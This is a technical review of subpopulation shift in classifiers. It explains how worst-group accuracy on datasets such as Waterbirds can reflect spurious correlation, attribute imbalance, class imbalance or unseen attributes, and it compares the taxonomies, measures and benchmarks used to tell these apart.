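# Separating spurious correlation from attribute and class imbalance in subpopulation shift

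## Groups, worst-group accuracy and four reasons for a low score

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as a diagnosis for a scan. Developers usually judge it by average accuracy, the share of test inputs it labels correctly. A classifier can have high average accuracy and still fail most of the time on some kinds of input, which becomes a problem when those inputs are more common in use than they were in training. Researchers call this change in proportions subpopulation shift. They usually measure its effect by worst-group accuracy (WGA), the accuracy on the kind of input the classifier handles worst.

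A low WGA has four possible causes. Many researchers attribute it to a shortcut, meaning that the classifier relies on something that accompanied the label in training, such as the background of a photograph. But the background may instead be rare, the label may be rare, or the training data may lack a background or a pairing of background and label.

### The Waterbirds task

The standard test case is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird (a seabird or waterfowl) or a landbird. The background is an attribute, meaning a property of the input other than the label, and it shows either land (forest) or water (ocean or lake). The bird supplies the core features,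 which indicate the label wherever the model is used. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, each class appears equally often on both backgrounds.

A group is the set of examples that share one label and one attribute value, so Waterbirds has four groups. The 4,795 training images divide as follows.

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
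|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

The counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). Its table swaps the bird and background labels, so the arrangement here follows Sagawa and colleagues, whose smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land. The background indicates the right label in the two aligned groups, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and the wrong label in the two conflicting groups.

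Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model parameters that minimise the average loss over the training examples. The loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is. Every image counts equally, so if the loss per image is the same, landbirds on land contribute about 62 times as much to the average as waterbirds on land.

In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network this way and measured 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% WGA. They weighted the average by the training proportions, in which aligned groups make up 95%. The network labelled every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, and failed only on new images. Two recent papers report similar WGA for ERM, with 64.9% in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) and 57.3%, from a single run, in *Perturbation Sensitivity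 at Convergence* (2026). But Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with plain ERM in 2021, after trying 50 combinations of training settings and keeping the one with the best WGA on validation data. ERM baselines can evidently differ by more than 25 points between studies, so a gain over ERM means little unless the baseline was tuned equally carefully.

### What the score measures

For a classifier $f$ and a test set with $n_g$ examples in group $g$,

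$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the prediction for input $x_i$ matches its label $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. A classifier that scores 99%, 70%, 60% and 97% on the four groups has a WGA of 60%, and it keeps that WGA however much the other three improve. The number of test images in a group affects only how precise the estimate is.

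The training objective behind the score is a minimax problem:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\ell$ is the loss and $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. A group's risk is its expected loss. The inner maximum is the largest risk of any group, and the outer minimum is taken over $\theta$ to make that risk as small as possible.

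Sagawa and colleagues derive this formula from a broader requirement that the model do well on any mixture of the groups. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so it is highest when the mixture consists entirely of the worst group. A model that does well on its worst group therefore does well on every mixture. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest group loss on the training data. But when a large network fits every training image, it has almost no loss in any group, so the average and the largest group loss are both already close to their minimum. In the 2019 experiments, group DRO worked much better when a strong penalty on large weights prevented a perfect fit. It reached 84.6% WGA on Waterbirds, against 76.9% with the default penalty.

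Neither formula shows why a group does badly. Two crude classifiers can get the same scores for different reasons on a test set with equal numbers in all four groups. A background classifier labels every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird, so it gets the aligned groups entirely right and the conflicting groups entirely wrong. A constant classifier labels every bird a landbird, so it gets all landbirds right and all waterbirds wrong. Both have an average accuracy of 50% and a WGA of zero. They differ in reliance, meaning how far a prediction changes when only the attribute changes. If each bird were pasted onto the other background, the background classifier would reverse every answer, so its reliance is total, while the constant classifier would change none, so it has no reliance.

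### The same four counts in different cells

Training sets with the same group sizes can push a model towards either of these failures, or towards another, depending on which groups are large and which are small. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 images in groups of 450, 450, 50 and 50, and the test set again holds equal numbers of each group.

A spurious correlation is an association between attribute and label that holds in training but not at test time:

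| Spurious correlation | Land | Water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Waterbirds | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Both types of bird and both backgrounds are common in the training set. But 90% of the birds on water are waterbirds, and a classifier that uses only the background would label 900 of the 1,000 training images correctly.

Under attribute imbalance, some attribute values are much rarer than others, whatever the label:

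| Attribute imbalance | Land | Water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Waterbirds | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Half the birds on each background are waterbirds. A model that used only the background would get 500 images right, no better than chance, so training does not reward this shortcut. However, the model has only 100 images from which to learn to recognise a bird against water.

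Class imbalance means that some labels are much rarer than others, whatever the attribute:

| Class imbalance | Land | Water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Waterbirds | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The background is again uninformative, since 10% of the birds on each background are waterbirds. This time the constant classifier gets 900 images right.

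The smallest group has 50 images in all three tables, so group size does not identify the mechanism. Knowing which group fails helps only a little, because waterbirds on land are scarce under both the spurious correlation and the class imbalance, landbirds on water under the spurious correlation and the attribute imbalance, and waterbirds on water under the two imbalances. A report that the worst group is "waterbirds on land, 5% of the training data" could therefore describe either a spurious correlation or a class imbalance.

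The remaining mechanism is an unseen attribute or combination, one that occurs in the test set but not in training:

| Unseen attribute | Land | Water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Waterbirds | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

If the training set has equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds but all of them are on land, the background doesn't help predict the label. The model must still label birds on water, though it has seen no examples of them in training. If the training set instead has 500 landbirds on land and 500 waterbirds on water, with no landbirds on water or waterbirds on land, the background predicts the label perfectly. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement* includes a version of Waterbirds with such a perfect correlation, on which ERM's worst-group accuracy drops from 64.9% to 46.4%.

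*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) derives these four categories from a formal factorisation of the classifier and uses them in a benchmark of 20 algorithms. Real datasets usually mix them. The paper lists Waterbirds under attribute imbalance, class imbalance and spurious correlation, and the training counts support all three labels. Water appears in 26% of the images and waterbirds in 23%, and waterbirds make up 85% of the birds on water but under 2% of those on land.

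Even a table that looks pure is pure only with respect to the recorded attribute. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a class with $n$ examples and an irrelevant yes-or-no feature that is present half the time. The chance that all $n$ examples have the same value is $2^{1-n}$, which is 1 in 16 for five examples and negligible for the 100 waterbirds above. But photographs have many features, so the examples in a very small class will probably all share the same value of some irrelevant feature by chance. Class imbalance can therefore create a spurious correlation.

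### Class balancing and group balancing

The simplest corrections are class balancing, which makes every class count equally in training, and group balancing, which does the same for every group. Either can work by subsampling, which discards images from the larger classes or groups until all match the smallest, or by reweighting, which keeps every image but draws those from the smaller classes or groups more often or multiplies their loss. Terms vary between papers. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) notes that what it calls upsampling is called reweighting in the paper by Idrissi and colleagues. Class balancing needs only the labels, while group balancing also needs someone to record the attribute of each image.

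The table below shows how subsampling changes the example. Each cell lists landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, in that order.

| Mechanism | Original counts | After class balancing | After group balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 450, 50, 50, 450 | unchanged | 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| Attribute imbalance | 450, 50, 450, 50 | unchanged | 50, 50, 50, 50 |
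| Class imbalance | 450, 450, 50, 50 | about 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| Unseen attribute | 500, 0, 500, 0 | unchanged | impossible |

Class balancing changes only the class-imbalance set, because the other sets already have equal classes. Group balancing changes all three sets that have images in every group, and turns them into the same set of 200 images. Reweighting reaches the same proportions by giving each image in a group of 50 nine times the weight of an image in a group of 450, but it cannot make up for an empty group.

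We should therefore expect WGA to rise after group balancing under any of the first three mechanisms. Idrissi and colleagues expect group balancing to remove spurious correlations between class and attribute, which is correct for the training data. But under a pure attribute imbalance, there was no such correlation to begin with, and WGA may still rise.

On the real Waterbirds counts, class subsampling removes both the class and attribute imbalances but leaves the spurious correlation. It cuts the 3,682 landbirds at random to 1,113, the number of waterbirds, leaving about 1,057 landbirds on land and 56 on water. The waterbirds have the reverse split, with 56 on land and 1,057 on water. Less than a third of the original landbirds on water remain. LaBonte and colleagues found in 2024 that this step lowers WGA, and they attribute the drop to the lost images. Idrissi and colleagues also reported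 a lower WGA in 2021, with 82.4% after class subsampling compared with 85.5% for ERM. Group subsampling reached 89.1%, although it keeps only 224 images.

### Higher scores as proof of a repair

This matters because people often offer a higher WGA as proof that they have corrected a model's reliance on a shortcut. Idrissi and colleagues justify optimising WGA by saying that it "reduces the reliance" of classifiers on spurious correlations. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports, under the heading "Removing Spurious Correlations", that WGA on Waterbirds rose by 22.6% after background concepts were deleted from the image representations of CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) suppresses suspect concepts inside a trained classifier and reports gains of up to 17.9 points on the same task, although it also checks that its method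 recovers the known attribute.

When an intervention targets the background, it is plausible that WGA rises because the model stops using the background as a shortcut. That explanation is much weaker for methods that change which images the model sees. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* raises WGA from 57.3% to 80.8% by giving more weight to images that it flags as exceptions to the correlation, and most of the gain is in the two minority groups. This pattern would appear if the model had stopped using the background, but it might also appear if the model had only trained more on scarce images.

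*Mind the Tail* (2026) selects small training subsets by the visual concepts in them, and its subsets contain more conflicting images than those of rival methods. When random selection had to match the same group proportions, its WGA rose from 52.3% to 63.7%. This was still below the concept-based method, but the paper acknowledges that group composition may account for part of that method's gain. The choice of images within groups also mattered, since with the same quotas, selecting difficult images gave a WGA of 52.2% and selecting easy ones gave 64.0%.

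The inference can also fail in the opposite direction. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) studies classifiers that first score an image for named concepts and then compute the label from those scores, so an experimenter can delete the background concepts. Deleting them from one such model without retraining raised accuracy on landbirds on water by about 40 points. But accuracy on waterbirds fell by 23 points on land and 53 on water, even though the model no longer had direct access to the background concepts. Retraining it on bird concepts alone raised accuracy on the two conflicting groups by about 10 and 6 points.

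## How the taxonomies divide subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues derived their four mechanisms in 2023 from a formula for the ideal classifier, which uses the exact training proportions and always predicts the most probable label. The formula has separate factors for the core features, the attribute and the class. It follows from these factors that spurious correlation and class imbalance would mislead even the ideal classifier. A rare attribute that is unrelated to the label would not, so any harm it does must come from having too few examples to learn from.

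### The factorisation

Write $x$ for the input and $y$ for the label. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the label once the input is known, called the posterior:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid y)}{P(x)}\cdot P(y).$$

Yang and colleagues assume that the core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and the attribute $a$ together describe the input completely, so the pair can stand in for $x$. The probability of the pair is the probability of the core features times the probability of the attribute given those features. Splitting the numerator and the denominator in this way produces three factors:

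$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

The first factor is how much more common these core features are in class $y$ than overall. The second is how much more common the attribute is in class $y$ than among all inputs with the same core features, and it equals 1 if the attribute carries no extra information about the label. The third is the class's share of the data. With several attributes, the second factor becomes a product of one term per attribute if the attributes are independent of each other.

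Yang and colleagues treat the first factor as the same in training and testing, and define each mechanism by a condition on the other two. In the table below, $a'$ is another attribute value and $y'$ is another label.

| Mechanism | In training | At test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | $P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})\gg P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})$ | the two are equal |
| Attribute imbalance | $P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})\gg P(a'\mid y,x_{\text{core}})$ | the two are equal |
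| Class imbalance | $P(y)\gg P(y')$ | the two are equal |
| Unseen attribute or combination | $P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})=0$ for some $a$ | above 0 for every $a$ |

If the condition in the second row has to hold for only one label, the spurious-correlation set from the previous section also meets it, because 90% of its waterbirds are on water and 10% on land. The condition separates the two mechanisms only if it requires the same attribute value to be rare for every label. Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adopt three of the four types in *Mind the GAP*, and their definitions overlap in the same way. They say an attribute shift is present when the distribution of an attribute for a specific label differs between training and test, which is true of every spurious correlation.

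### One bird in odds

The formula is easier to use as odds. Dividing the posterior for one label by the posterior for the other cancels both denominators, which leaves

$$\frac{P(y_1\mid x)}{P(y_0\mid x)}=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y_1)}{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y_0)}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y_1,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid y_0,x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(y_1)}{P(y_0)}.$$

Take a slightly blurred photograph of a waterbird, in which the bird itself favours "waterbird" by 4 to 1. Suppose also that within each class the background does not depend on what the bird looks like. The 1,000-image training sets from the previous section then give these odds in favour of "waterbird":

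| Training set | Bird on land | Bird on water |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 4 × 1 × 1, or 4 to 1 | 4 × 1 × 1, or 4 to 1 |
| Spurious correlation | 4 × 1/9 × 1, or 4 to 9 | 4 × 9 × 1, or 36 to 1 |
| Attribute imbalance | 4 × 1 × 1, or 4 to 1 | 4 × 1 × 1, or 4 to 1 |
| Class imbalance | 4 × 1 × 1/9, or 4 to 9 | 4 × 1 × 1/9, or 4 to 9 |
| No birds on water | 4 × 1 × 1, or 4 to 1 | undefined |
| No waterbirds on land, no landbirds on water | 0 | infinite |

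Under the spurious correlation, the land background lowers the odds of "waterbird" by a factor of 9, which reverses the prediction. The same bird on water is still classified correctly. The class imbalance lowers the odds by the same factor on both backgrounds. Under attribute imbalance, water is equally rare in both classes, so its low probability cancels when the classes are compared, and the prediction doesn't change.

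The ideal classifier is right about the training distribution here, since 9 of every 13 training images that look like this one and show land are of landbirds. Its prediction goes wrong only when the proportions change, because in a test set with equal groups four out of five such images show waterbirds. A sharp photograph that favours "waterbird" by 99 to 1 still favours it by 11 to 1 after either penalty, so not all images are affected.

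The attribute factor is zero divided by zero when the training set has no birds on water, so the formula gives no prediction. If one combination of bird and background is missing, the factor is zero or infinite, and the background determines the prediction however clear the bird is.

The same arithmetic shows how much each mechanism contributes to the real Waterbirds counts. Landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land 62 to 1, which combines a factor of about 19 from the background with a factor of 3.3 from the class proportions. For landbirds on water, the background favours the wrong label by about 19 to 1, but the class proportions favour the right label by 3.3 to 1, so the total odds against the right label are only 5.7 to 1. The spurious correlation is therefore equally strong for the two groups whose background conflicts with their label, but the class proportions make their total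 odds very different.

### Why a rare attribute does not change the ideal prediction

The cancellation in the attribute-imbalance row is general. If the attribute is independent of the label given the core features, then $P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})=P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})$, and the attribute factor is 1 whether the attribute appears in half of the images or one in a thousand. This follows from the formula, but it is hard to reconcile with the table in which Yang and colleagues summarise the effect of each mechanism.

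In that table, Yang and colleagues infer that the posterior is much higher for the common attribute value than for the rare one, but they overlook the denominator. In the attribute-imbalance set, 90% of waterbirds are on land, but so are 90% of all birds, and the other 10% of each group are on water. The conclusion holds only if the rare attribute is also related to the label, which would make it a spurious correlation. Just below the formula, they note that attributes independent of the label contribute nothing. Their table makes more sense as a description of trained models, which may well be less confident about kinds of input that were rare in training.

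A more detailed model leads to the same result. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set with two classes and one two-valued attribute using three numbers: the share of one class, and for each class the share of examples whose attribute agrees with the label. In that order, the values are 50%, 90% and 90% for the spurious-correlation set, 50%, 10% and 90% for the attribute-imbalance set, and 10%, 50% and 50% for the class-imbalance set. The attribute is independent of the label exactly when the two agreement rates add up to 100%.

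Pan and colleagues then assume that the features follow bell curves around the value for each class and each attribute. The separability of the label or the attribute is the distance between its two bell curves relative to their spread. Their equations give the linear classifier with the highest accuracy on the training distribution. The table below shows its accuracy on each group when the separability is 2 for both label and background, as in their own illustration. They report the 92.1% for equal groups, and the other figures come from solving their equations for the three example sets.

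| Training set | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Spurious correlation | 96.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% | 96.7% |
| Attribute imbalance | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Class imbalance | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.8% | 73.8% |

The best classifier for the spurious-correlation set gives the background about 0.39 times the weight of the bird. The best classifier for the class-imbalance set gives the background no weight but requires stronger evidence to predict "waterbird". The attribute imbalance changes neither the weights nor the threshold. If a real model trained on such a set does worse on water, it is because the model had only 100 images from which to learn what birds on water look like. More images of birds on water should then help even if they remain 10% of the training set,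 whereas more data in the same proportions would not fix the other two problems.

### When the core features settle the label

A second consequence concerns spurious correlation when the core features determine the label, as they do when the bird is clearly visible. Knowing the label then adds nothing to what the core features already reveal, so the attribute factor for the true label is again 1. The posterior of the true label is also 1, whatever the background and however rare the class, because the core features give that label infinite odds, which no finite penalty can overcome.

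The ideal classifier would therefore ignore the background in every clear photograph, even if 95% of the waterbirds in the training set were on water. Trained networks do not ignore it, so part of their reliance on the background must come from how they learn. The factorisation cannot represent that part because it describes probabilities and does not include a learning procedure.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, isolated this effect in a small experiment. Each example consisted of 300 numbers: a core feature that always equalled the label, a shortcut that agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and was ten times larger in scale, and noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model classified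 every training example correctly but less than 40% of the test examples, although the core feature alone would have given a perfect score. Its accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% on those where it didn't.

Puli and colleagues attribute the result to ordinary gradient-based training. Among linear models that fit all the training data, such training tends towards the one with the smallest weights that keeps every example at least a fixed distance from the decision boundary. A large-scale shortcut needs only a small weight, and the model can memorise the few examples that the shortcut gets wrong by fitting their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that the model then depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the conflicting group is small enough and the shortcut's scale and the number of noise features are large enough.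 They also prove that, when there are fewer features than examples, a model that keeps all examples at the same distance from the boundary uses only the core feature.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that this experiment combines. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in training, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In synthetic data with two features, linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer made a model over-rely on the more available feature. Puli and colleagues' linear model was strongly biased, perhaps because they made the shortcut so much larger than the core feature.

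Real datasets probably contain both sources of reliance on the background. Some birds are blurred, distant or half hidden, and for these the background improves predictions on the training data. It adds nothing for clearly visible birds, and a network that still uses it for them learned to do so during training.

### The earlier division into three shifts

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, had already divided the field differently. They compared 19 methods on six datasets and trained more than 85,000 models. They treat the label as one attribute among several, $y^1,\dots,y^K$, and factorise the data instead of the posterior:

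$$p(y^{1:K},x)=p(y^{1:K})\cdot p(x\mid y^{1:K}).$$

The second factor describes what an input with given attributes looks like, and they assume it never changes. In their running example of coloured shapes, a red heart looks the same in training and at test, but red hearts may become more or less common. All shifts are therefore changes in the first factor. They also assume that all combinations of attributes are equally frequent at test.

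"A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift" defines three shifts. In a spurious correlation, two attributes are correlated in training but not at test, which matters most when one of them is the label. In low-data drift, some attribute values are much rarer in training than at test. Unseen data shift is the special case in which a value never appears in training. These shifts correspond closely but not completely to the four mechanisms.

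| Mechanism | Yang and colleagues | Wiles and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | spurious correlations | spurious correlation |
| Attribute imbalance | attribute imbalance | low-data drift |
| Class imbalance | class imbalance | no separate type |
| Unseen attribute value | attribute generalization | unseen data shift, if training includes at least two other values |
| Unseen combination of seen values | attribute generalization | an extreme spurious correlation |

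Wiles and colleagues have no separate name for class imbalance because of how they assign the shifts. For a label and one other attribute, the proportions of the groups depend on $p(\text{attribute})$ and $p(\text{label}\mid\text{attribute})$. Wiles and colleagues assign low-data drift and unseen data shift to the first and spurious correlation to the second. In the class-imbalance set, the backgrounds are equally common, so $p(\text{attribute})$ is balanced and neither of its two shifts applies. $p(\text{label}\mid\text{attribute})$ is imbalanced, since only 10% of the birds on either background are waterbirds, but it is the same for both backgrounds, so there is no spurious correlation. A rare label could be called low-data drift, since the label is formally an attribute, but Wiles and colleagues do not discuss that case.

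They also require the training data to include at least two values of an attribute before the model is tested on a third, because a model trained on only one value cannot learn that the attribute is irrelevant. The example set with 1,000 birds on land and none on water fails this condition. Yang and colleagues do not require this, so their category includes harder problems.

The earlier framework handles attribute imbalance better. It describes a rare attribute as a change in the data, without any claim about the ideal prediction, so it avoids the contradiction in the later framework.

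### Measures of degree and what they leave out

Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each dataset shows each mechanism. For spurious correlation they use the normalised mutual information between attribute $A$ and label $Y$:

$$\text{NMI}=\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}.$$

The entropy $H$ is the uncertainty about a variable, which is greatest when all its values are equally common. The mutual information $I$ is how much of the uncertainty about the label disappears once the attribute is known. NMI is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Cramér's V has the same range and comes from the chi-squared test. For a table of two labels and two attribute values with counts $n_{11}$, $n_{12}$, $n_{21}$ and $n_{22}$, it is

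$$V=\frac{|n_{11}n_{22}-n_{12}n_{21}|}{\sqrt{R_1R_2C_1C_2}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the row totals and $C_1$ and $C_2$ the column totals. For attribute and class imbalance they use normalised entropy, the entropy divided by its largest possible value, so that 1 means perfectly even. For unseen attributes and combinations they only check whether the test set contains a group that the training set lacks.

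The example spurious-correlation set has an NMI of 0.53 and a Cramér's V of 0.80. A 90-to-10 split between two classes or two attribute values has a normalised entropy of 0.47.

The table below covers Waterbirds and four other datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, where the label is whether the hair is blond and the attribute is sex. In CheXpert, the label is whether a chest X-ray shows any illness, and the attribute combines race and sex. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs that a model must classify as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and its attribute is whether a negation such as "no" or "never" occurs. NICO++ contains photographs of 60 classes of objects in six contexts, such as grass or water. The last column lists the mechanisms that Yang and colleagues assign to each dataset.

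| Dataset | NMI | Cramér's V | Attribute entropy | Class entropy | Listed mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.78 | spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| CelebA | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.61 | spurious correlation, class imbalance |
| CheXpert | below 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.47 | attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| MultiNLI | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.99 | attribute imbalance |
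| NICO++ | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.98 | attribute imbalance, class imbalance, unseen combinations |

Yang and colleagues report an NMI of 0.67 for Waterbirds, which the group counts confirm. Recomputing it from their other printed figures gives 0.46, because they use natural logarithms for mutual information and base-2 logarithms for entropy.

Waterbirds, the standard test case for spurious correlation, has a far stronger spurious correlation than the other datasets that researchers use for the same purpose. The next highest Cramér's V among the 12 datasets is 0.41.

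The mechanisms listed for a dataset do not always follow from its numbers. MultiNLI has no tick for spurious correlation, although its Cramér's V is close to CelebA's and Yang and colleagues describe negation as highly correlated with the contradiction label. NICO++ has ticks for both attribute and class imbalance, although its attributes and classes are almost evenly spread. It differs from the other datasets in its missing combinations of class and context, which Yang and colleagues created by removing from training every pairing with fewer than 75 images.

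Six of the 12 datasets are listed under more than one mechanism, or seven if MultiNLI is counted as mixed. Yang and colleagues still group each dataset by its dominant mechanism when they compare algorithms, so an average result "for spurious correlation" is an average over datasets that also have other problems.

All these measures depend only on counts of labels and attributes. They ignore how easily a model can detect the attribute in the input, which mattered in the experiments of Puli and colleagues and of Hermann and colleagues. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the omission but expect that most attributes in their datasets, such as words and backgrounds, are easy to infer. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) give a counterexample in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*: a model that sees only shades of grey cannot exploit a correlation between digits and colours,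 however strong it is.

Bell and colleagues propose a measure that depends on the model. They train one network with ERM and another with group reweighting, then compare the probabilities the two assign to the correct labels in the worst test group. Their statistic $K$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the reweighted network's probability to the ERM network's. On altered versions of Waterbirds, $K$ changed as a measure of reliance should. It rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

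They interpret $K$ as the difficulty that spurious correlation adds to a task, but their 2024 values suggest that it also reflects other difficulties. CheXpert scores 1.35 and Waterbirds 1.32, although the attribute in CheXpert is almost unrelated to the label. This is probably because group weights also correct class imbalance, and CheXpert's classes are split 90 to 10. CelebA has the highest value, 2.39, with a moderate correlation and a marked class imbalance. MultiNLI and NICO++ score −0.15 and −0.47, so reweighting slightly reduced performance on the worst group. $K$ is therefore best read as a measure of how much group weights help on a dataset, regardless of why they help.

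### How SubpopBench compares algorithms

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, SubpopBench, on their taxonomy. The 2023 version covers 20 algorithms and 12 datasets, and they trained over 10,000 models for it. Six datasets contain everyday photographs, two contain general text, three contain chest X-rays and one contains clinical notes. Yang and colleagues now list a thirteenth on the project's website.

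The algorithms include plain ERM, methods designed for groups, such as group DRO, and class-imbalance methods such as ReWeight, which reweights the classes. Others mix pairs of training images or try to learn features that do not vary with the attribute. Methods that use last-layer retraining first learn features in the ordinary way, then refit the final layer on balanced data.

To keep the comparison fair, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of training settings for each algorithm. They picked the combination that did best on validation data, trained with it three times from different random starting points and reported the average. Nearly all the image models start from the same pretrained ResNet-50 network, and the models for general text start from the pretrained language model BERT. They tuned ERM the same way as the other algorithms, which matters because its baseline scores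 vary widely between studies.

They ran the benchmark in three settings, which differ in who knows the attributes:

| Attributes in training | Attributes in validation | How they choose the settings |
|---|---|---|
| known | known | highest WGA on the test set |
| unknown | known | highest WGA on the validation set |
| unknown | unknown | highest worst-class accuracy on the validation set |

In the first setting, Yang and colleagues deliberately select models by their test results to find the best score each algorithm could reach. A developer could not count on matching those scores in practice. The main results come from the third setting, which they consider the hardest and most realistic.

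Without attributes, an algorithm cannot form groups. Three of the 20 algorithms need attributes in training, so the second and third settings exclude them. The other group methods use classes instead of groups, so group DRO, for instance, minimises the largest class loss. These methods keep their names even though they now work differently. LISA normally mixes images across attribute values or labels, but in the third setting it has exactly the same scores as Mixup, a general mixing method, on all 12 datasets.

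This fallback limits which mechanisms a method can correct. ReWeight can still counteract class imbalance, but it becomes ERM when the classes are equal in size. Accordingly, the two methods score the same on the two datasets with perfectly equal classes, with 76.8% on ImageNetBG and 27.7% on Living17.

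## When a spurious attribute predicts the label

Trained networks use the background even in clear photographs, where the ideal classifier would ignore it. Nagarajan and two colleagues studied tasks so easy that nothing seems to force networks to do this, and found two causes, the position of the training examples and their proportions. Sagawa and colleagues found a related cause in large models that can memorise their training data.

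### Easy tasks that still go wrong

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study tasks in which the core features always determine the label and have the same distribution in training and at test. The attribute has two values and is independent of the core features within each class. The classifier receives the attribute as a separate number, so it does not have to disentangle it from the rest of the input. These conditions exclude simpler explanations for why a classifier relies on the attribute, such as birds that are too blurred to identify.

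In the simplest such task, each example consists of two numbers, a core feature and an attribute. The core feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and the attribute agrees with the label in, for example, 95% of examples. The examples occupy four points, the corners of a rectangle. The maximum-margin classifier is the linear classifier with the smallest weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1 for the correct label. Here it gives the attribute zero weight, however rare the conflicting examples are, because the margin depends on where the points lie, not on how many examples share each point.

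The result was different on a slightly more realistic task. Nagarajan and colleagues divided MNIST's handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They converted each image into a long list of random features, so that a linear classifier could separate the whole training set, and appended the attribute to the list. In the test set, the attribute always indicated the wrong label. The maximum-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as they raised the agreement between attribute and label in training from 50% to 100%.

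### The geometric skew

Real digits vary within a class, and some are hard to classify. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the maximum-margin classifier needs larger weights as the training set grows, both on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They do not explain this growth, but suspect that larger sets contain more rare, difficult examples.

Let $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ be the size of the smallest core-feature weights that separate the whole training set, and $\lVert w_{\min}\rVert$ the size of the smallest that separate only the conflicting groups. The conflicting groups contain few examples, so $\lVert w_{\min}\rVert$ is much smaller. A classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the attribute for the aligned examples and the core features mainly for the conflicting ones. The gap between the two sizes is the geometric skew.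 For an attribute with the values +1 and −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the weight on the attribute, $w_{\text{sp}}$, satisfies

$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1,\qquad r=\frac{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}.$$

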